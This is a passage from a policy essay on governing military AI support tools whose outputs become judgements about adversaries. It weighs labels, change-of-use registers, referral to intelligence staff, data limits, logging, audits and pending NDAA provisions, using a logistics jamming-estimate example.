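A version for support tools could therefore drop the question about method and ask instead whether the output states or implies a judgement about an adversary's situation, capability or intention, and whether it goes to anyone outside the tool's approved work. The amber triangle could then stay on the workshop's screen without any formal process, but the rule would apply when the logistics officer copied it into the daily report. A planner's estimate of ambush risk would remain exempt as long as only the planner's own section used it. This adaptation goes well beyond what Simmons-Edler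 and colleagues propose.

Congress may adopt a behaviour-based rule for decisions on the use of force. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would make the department update its policies on AI that will "support, recommend, or materially influence" such decisions. The new policies would have to set requirements for approval, testing, human involvement, auditability and rapid revalidation. The maintenance tool's estimate might count as a material influence if the commander shelled the supposed jammer, but it would not if the commander only sent a convoy by a longer road.

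The section is not law. It was in the bill that the committee approved in June 2026, according to JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The House passed the bill on 22 July, though reports of the vote differ. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm briefing, reports 216 to 212, while MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports 219 to 206. The Senate's version had already stalled on 14 July, when a vote to begin debate failed.

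In mid-November, committee staff were negotiating a compromise that could change or omit section 1513. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expected the policy bill and the defence spending bill to "get resolved at the same time". If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both versions expire and a new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both houses, starts again.

A content rule is easy to apply to a narrow tool. A reviewer can read the list of causes the tool can report, see "jamming", and know that the rule may apply. A language model has no such list, so the department would need software to scan its answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gives 100,000 answers a day and that 200 of them contain a judgement about an adversary. A filter that catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would produce 190 correct alerts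 and 998 false ones each day. No intelligence section could read them all. Scanning only the text that staff put into reports and briefings would be more practical.

People could also avoid the rule unintentionally. "Expect receiver failures on the northern route until Friday" doesn't mention an enemy, but it is based on the assumption that the jamming will continue. An agent's judgement about the enemy may appear only in an intermediate step. This weakness could soon matter more, since the Senate bill would set up a department-wide system for using agents. Developers might also delete "jamming" from the list to avoid the rule, and the workshop would lose a useful diagnosis.

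Of the historical cases, a content rule best fits the Canadian team in Toronto, whose members did not realise that they were gathering intelligence. A novice can more easily answer "Does this product describe people or groups outside the armed forces?" than "Is this intelligence?". The rule would have helped less with the other Canadian team, which ignored clear orders about its online accounts.

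### A fresh approval when the use changes

A change-of-use review needs a record of each tool's existing purpose. The Department of the Air Force keeps a register of AI projects called CLARA. At its launch, the service's AI office described it as a central place to share information, track progress and encourage collaboration, according to MeriTalk. Air Force Materiel Command, which buys and maintains much of the service's equipment, plans to enter all its AI uses in CLARA. Its plan, dated 1 September 2026, allows about six months for this and for listing the command's data stores, skills and gaps in governance, ExecutiveGov reported. Weekly working groups and a monthly board will oversee the plan.

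CLARA's stated aims do not include approving a use or a change of use. The Air Force could turn such a register into a review by having each entry state the tool's purpose, users, data and outputs, and requiring the board's consent to change any of them. The maintenance tool's entry might read "predicts and explains receiver faults, for workshop staff, from fault logs". Adding "jamming" would change the outputs, and putting the result on a logistics dashboard would change the users. If the board met monthly, the average wait for a decision would be about two weeks. If someone from the stores section attended, the board might hear about faulty batches of parts before the tool produced its first estimate, which would then be 52 per cent instead of 69.

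The command also has good reasons to let uses spread. Under its strategy, staff should reuse existing tools before they build new ones. Demica Reeves, its data and AI officer, advises people to begin with small tasks and says that over time "you'll figure out what it can be used for". This is a sensible way to learn about software, but it is also how tools begin to drift from their original uses. The Air Force also extended an AI tool for planning munitions to new users across all its major commands, according to ExecutiveGov. Munitions forecasts depend on estimates of enemy activity, and an estimate that suits one command may not suit another.

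The European Union's AI Act of 2024 offers a civilian model. It excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not apply to the maintenance tool. The Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use, including its context and conditions, that the provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. Some purposes, such as selecting job applicants, generally make a system "high-risk", which brings extra duties.

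A company that sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants will take on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system once the rules on such systems apply. It will have to manage the risks, keep technical documents and have the system assessed against the Act's requirements. A system that is already high-risk needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that alters the intended purpose or affects whether the system meets the requirements.

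A military version of this rule would assign the duty that is missing in the jamming example. The first section to use the workshop's estimate as intelligence about the enemy would have to answer for the estimate as if that section had built the tool. The section head would need to hold this duty, because a junior officer who copies a line into a report may not realize that the estimate's purpose has changed.

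American law already requires part of this. Section 1533 of the 2026 defence act creates a team to write a standard method for assessing AI models, and orders the department to set up a process for submitting, reviewing and approving uses of those models. The depth of each assessment will depend on the risk of the "ultimate" use. The method is due by June 2027, and the department must assess its major systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that "major" covers only systems with at least 500 users a year in the department, and worry that a powerful system with few users could escape assessment. So could a maintenance tool with 80 users at one depot, even if hundreds of people saw its conclusions on a map.

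The reviews could create a lot of paperwork. The department had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and if each changed once a quarter there would be about 1,500 reviews a year. Officials could let most changes through without a meeting and send the board only those that add a judgement about an adversary or a new group of readers. They would also have to define what counts as a change. Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that Directive 3000.09, the weapons policy, does not define a "substantial" update or set how often engineers should re-evaluate a model that keeps learning. A supplier could avoid review by describing a tool's purpose as "support to operations", because almost nothing would then count as a change.

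TALON shows that a deadline is not enough, since the agency that ran the database did not carry out the 90-day reviews. A register could avoid this by making approvals lapse unless renewed. For a maintenance tool, only the new use should lapse, so that the feed to the commander's briefing would stop but the workshop could go on repairing lorries.

### Labels and referral to the intelligence staff

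If an estimate leaves the logistics section, a record of its origin should go with it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical targeting system that shows a confidence level and sources beside every target on its list. They would require operators to review each target at every stage and the department to keep a readable record of the system's reasoning. The jamming symbol needs a simpler safeguard, which could be a label stating that a machine inferred jamming from receiver faults, that it put the chance at 52 per cent against 26 for a faulty batch and 22 for ordinary failure, and that the J2 had not checked this. The label should also state that engineers had tested the tool on breakdowns but not on jamming, because the word "tested" alone can lead readers to trust the tool too much.

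The label would also carry an identifier for the original fault records. When the J2's summary came back through the shared platform, the maintenance tool could use the identifier to avoid counting the same evidence twice. This would have prevented the false rise from 69 to 98 per cent in the earlier calculation.

The disclosure rules for intelligence agencies and press offices do not cover a message from the logistics staff (J4) to the commander. Extending one of these rules to such messages would take little work if the software attached the disclosure label automatically, but much more if officers had to type it.

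Referring estimates to the J2 takes more staff time, and how much depends on which estimates are referred. Suppose a command plans 60 convoys a day, a tool rates the danger on three roads for each convoy, and an analyst needs ten minutes to check a rating. Six estimates a day reach other staffs, and one of those could lead to an attack.

| Estimates that go to the J2 | Number a day | Analysts' time |
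|---|---|---|
| All estimates of the enemy | 180 | 30 hours |
| Those that reach other staffs | 6 | 1 hour |
| Those that could lead to an attack | 1 | 10 minutes |

Checking everything would take nearly four analysts on eight-hour shifts away from their own work. Checking the six seems manageable for a large headquarters, but not always for a small one.

Intelligence agencies are already allowed to issue urgent products first and add the full sourcing later. A J4 could likewise send the jamming estimate at once, marked as unchecked, and the J2 could confirm, correct or withdraw it within a few hours. If the J2 fell behind, the mark would stay, so the commander would at least know that the estimate had not been checked.

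A rule that held warnings back until the J2 had confirmed them could do harm. Suppose jamming would delay an unprepared convoy by six hours, and handing out paper maps would take 20 minutes and prevent the delay. If the chance of jamming is 52 per cent, the maps save about three hours on average. They still save about two if it is 34 per cent, the estimate when the developers assumed that jamming was rarer. The commander should therefore hand out the maps without waiting. Shelling a suspected transmitter on the same evidence would be reckless, so the need for a check depends on the decision as well as on the estimate.

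Readers may stop noticing labels. If 35 of the 40 symbols on a map carry a warning, the warning does not help the commander choose which ones to question. The J4 should therefore leave ordinary stock figures unlabelled and mark only judgements about an adversary. Labels also get lost when somebody retypes a line or photographs a screen, so the software would have to keep them attached in exports and slides. Even then, an officer could describe the symbol in a briefing without mentioning its label.

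Labels would have addressed the fault that the Inspector General found in the Pentagon policy office's briefings on Iraq. The slide that listed the Prague meeting as a known contact could have carried the line "the intelligence agencies doubt that this meeting took place". Letting the agencies block the briefing would have suppressed the policy staff's dissent, and dissent has value, since the agencies were wrong about Iraq's weapons. For the same reason, the J2 should be able to attach a comment to the jamming estimate but not veto it.

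### Limits on data by purpose

Access controls usually depend on who the user is. A platform could also restrict access by task, giving a maintenance tool only the records it needs for maintenance. The tool would receive fault codes, part numbers and routes but not intelligence summaries, so it could not treat the J2's report as new evidence.

Strict limits can also make an estimate worse. The maintenance tool gave a figure of 69 per cent because it lacked the stores section's data on faulty batches, and a rule confining it to fault logs would have kept that mistake in place. The tool also needs an estimate of how often the enemy jams routes, and the J2's is better than the developers' guess. The platform could send it that one figure, with its source and date, without giving it access to the intelligence database. A sensible limit would allow the tool broad access to records that might supply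 an innocent explanation while restricting its access to intelligence reports.

Purpose limits are simplest to set for a tool that covers one subject. The Department of the Air Force has approved eJARVIS, an AI application for analysing data on the energy, utilities and resilience of its bases, according to Secretary of the Air Force Public Affairs' *Air Force advances secure AI capabilities with IL5 approval for VIA’s eJARVIS*. This is a security approval and does not show that the application restricts what users conclude from the data. A platform such as Maven, which serves many staffs, is much harder to divide by purpose.

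Current policy favours joining data together, and Congress may encourage more of it. Section 214 of the House committee's bill would have the department look for ways to feed near-real-time monitoring data from weapon platforms into command, logistics and maintenance systems, which could let a mechanic learn of a fault sooner. Limits on joining data would delay some useful connections, and an officer with a deadline will look for a way round the limits. Even a well-designed limit would not stop a model from inferring information it was not given. In experiments on forum posts, models could work out personal details after software had removed the obvious clues.

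Logs are therefore at least as important as the limits. A useful log would record what went into the tool, which version produced the output, and where people sent it. An investigator could then trace the commander's symbol back to the receivers. For an agent, the log would also need to include intermediate steps, because the judgement about the enemy may appear nowhere else. The EU's AI Act again offers a model. It requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and the organisations that use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months.

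Storage is fairly cheap, but the oversight system's records need protection because they create another aggregation risk. A spy who read a year of supply officers' questions about enemy ports would learn what the command was planning.

A log would have shown how much personal information the Dutch pandemic centre's monitoring tool had processed. But if the log had included the Facebook comments, the army would have held personal data without a legal basis for even longer. The log could instead have recorded search terms, sources and the number of comments. A log would not have helped with the Canadian team that worked from home on its own computers.

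### Intelligence oversight for support units

The most direct remedy would be to apply the intelligence rules to support units that produce assessments. The department could either designate a supply section as a defense intelligence component or extend only the analytic standards to the section's judgements about adversaries.

Designating a unit as an intelligence component would be a mistake in most cases. The rules that protect Americans restrict intelligence components, but they also let those components collect some information that an ordinary unit may not. A supply section could gain wider powers to gather information without getting any better at judging whether the enemy was jamming a road. It would also need more training, lawyers and security arrangements than an occasional amber warning triangle justifies.

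Extending the standards is more promising. The department could amend Instruction 3115.17, which applies ICD 203 to military headquarters, so that a shorter set of requirements covers any assessment of an adversary that a support unit sends to a commander. The unit would have to state the evidence, the likelihood, the main alternative and the name of the person who checked the assessment. Under ICD 505, the AI directive for intelligence agencies, the treatment of an office chatbot already depends on its use.

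Someone still has to check the assessments, and logistics officers are not trained to do it. A J2 could lend an analyst to the J4 for an hour or two each day. In the jamming example, the analyst would ask what else could break so many receivers at once, and the stores clerk at the next desk might know. Analysts are scarce, though, and small units may not be able to spare those hours. The analyst may also come to share the J4's wish to keep convoys moving, and so stop asking awkward questions.

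Principles alone would not put that person in place. Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, drew on their work for a national commission on AI and observed that agencies often struggle to put high-level goals into practice. Their recommendations for putting a system into service cover monitoring and upkeep as well as initial deployment. The maintenance tool's estimate would go wrong after deployment, when the enemy changed its habits or a supplier changed a part.

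In the Dutch debate, Bart van den Bosch suggested a closely similar arrangement, in which army staff would be placed temporarily with the military intelligence service. If the pandemic centre's analysts had worked there, they would have had supervisors used to such questions. But reports on hospital beds would then have come from an intelligence service, and hospitals and mayors might have been less willing to cooperate. Shipping companies could be similarly reluctant to give an American supply agency the data it needs if it took on the intelligence label.

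The Barrier Removal Board could also waive an amendment of this kind. A short clause in the annual defence act would be more durable, though harder to correct if it turned out badly.

### Inspectors, legislatures and independent bodies

Outside reviewers can find problems that the people who built or used a tool did not notice. An inspector general could pick symbols at random from commanders' maps and trace each one to its source. If one symbol in 20 came from a tool that nobody had approved for the purpose, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. If only one in 100 did, a sample of that size would include none more often than not, and the inspectors would need about 300 symbols for the same 95 per cent chance of finding one. Tracing 60 symbols at half an hour each would take about four working days with good logs, but it might be impossible without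 them.

This kind of audit would find the jamming symbol even if every officer involved believed it was a fault report. It would also measure how often such symbols occur, which no published audit has done. But it would take place after the convoy had already taken the longer road.

The House bill would set up a programme to report, track, analyse and correct AI "incidents and vulnerabilities" across the department. MeriTalk lists it among the provisions of the version the House passed. The programme could collect cases from many depots, so a Navy yard could learn from an Army workshop's mistake. Its value here depends on whether "incidents" include cases where a tool works as its developers intended but people use its output for something else. The maintenance tool has not malfunctioned or leaked data, so staff might see nothing to report.

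Section 1061 of the 2026 act also requires the department to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of waiving its policy on autonomous weapons, as Basumallik and colleagues explain. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex, and must give the system, the reasons for the waiver and its expected duration. Congress could require the same notice when the Barrier Removal Board waives an analytic standard or a review of an AI tool. A notice would not delay the software, so it fits the department's case for speed better than another approval would.

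The committees may be more willing to do this in 2027. Adam Smith, the Democrat in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has promised more public testimony from senior officials and a revived subcommittee for oversight and investigations, according to Greenberg Traurig. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists AI companies, surveillance and government technology among the topics Democrats have announced so far. Errors in maintenance software would have to compete with these topics for attention.

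A single committee on AI could examine both intelligence and ordinary defence budgets. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a select panel. Lau and colleagues report that some of the Democrats due to chair committees opposed such a panel because it could take work away from them. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer defeated a rival for the Democratic leadership who had backed a joint committee on AI, and has not stated his own position. Congress is therefore likely to keep the current division of labour, in which the intelligence committees seldom see a budget for repair software.

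An independent agency would be less exposed to elections. Canada's national security review agency already examines whether the military keeps a record of which approved operation its online collection serves. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a voluntary international consortium that would develop standards for AI weapons and coordinate audits, while each government's own staff would test its systems. States might agree to compare methods for testing a missile's targeting software. They would be less likely to show one another their supply tools, since estimates of shortages and enemy jamming reveal weaknesses.

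Outside review can come late. The Inspector General reported on the Iraq briefings more than four years after the policy office gave them. A random audit every year would at least happen without a senator's letter requesting it.

### Testing the arrangements in an exercise

Labels, logs and a limited form of referral seem the best place to start, because a commander could order them under existing authority without delaying the warning. Once these are in place, a register and outside audits would be more useful, because officials could compare a tool's intended purpose with where its outputs had gone.

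The department could test this during a military exercise. Two headquarters would face the same events with the same maintenance tool, one with labels and referral and one without. Observers would count false beliefs about the opposing force, useful warnings that arrived late or not at all, and the hours the J2 spent on checks. Some clusters of faults should come from bad parts and some from real jamming. One exercise would not settle the matter, but it would give officials a measured figure for the delay they object to.
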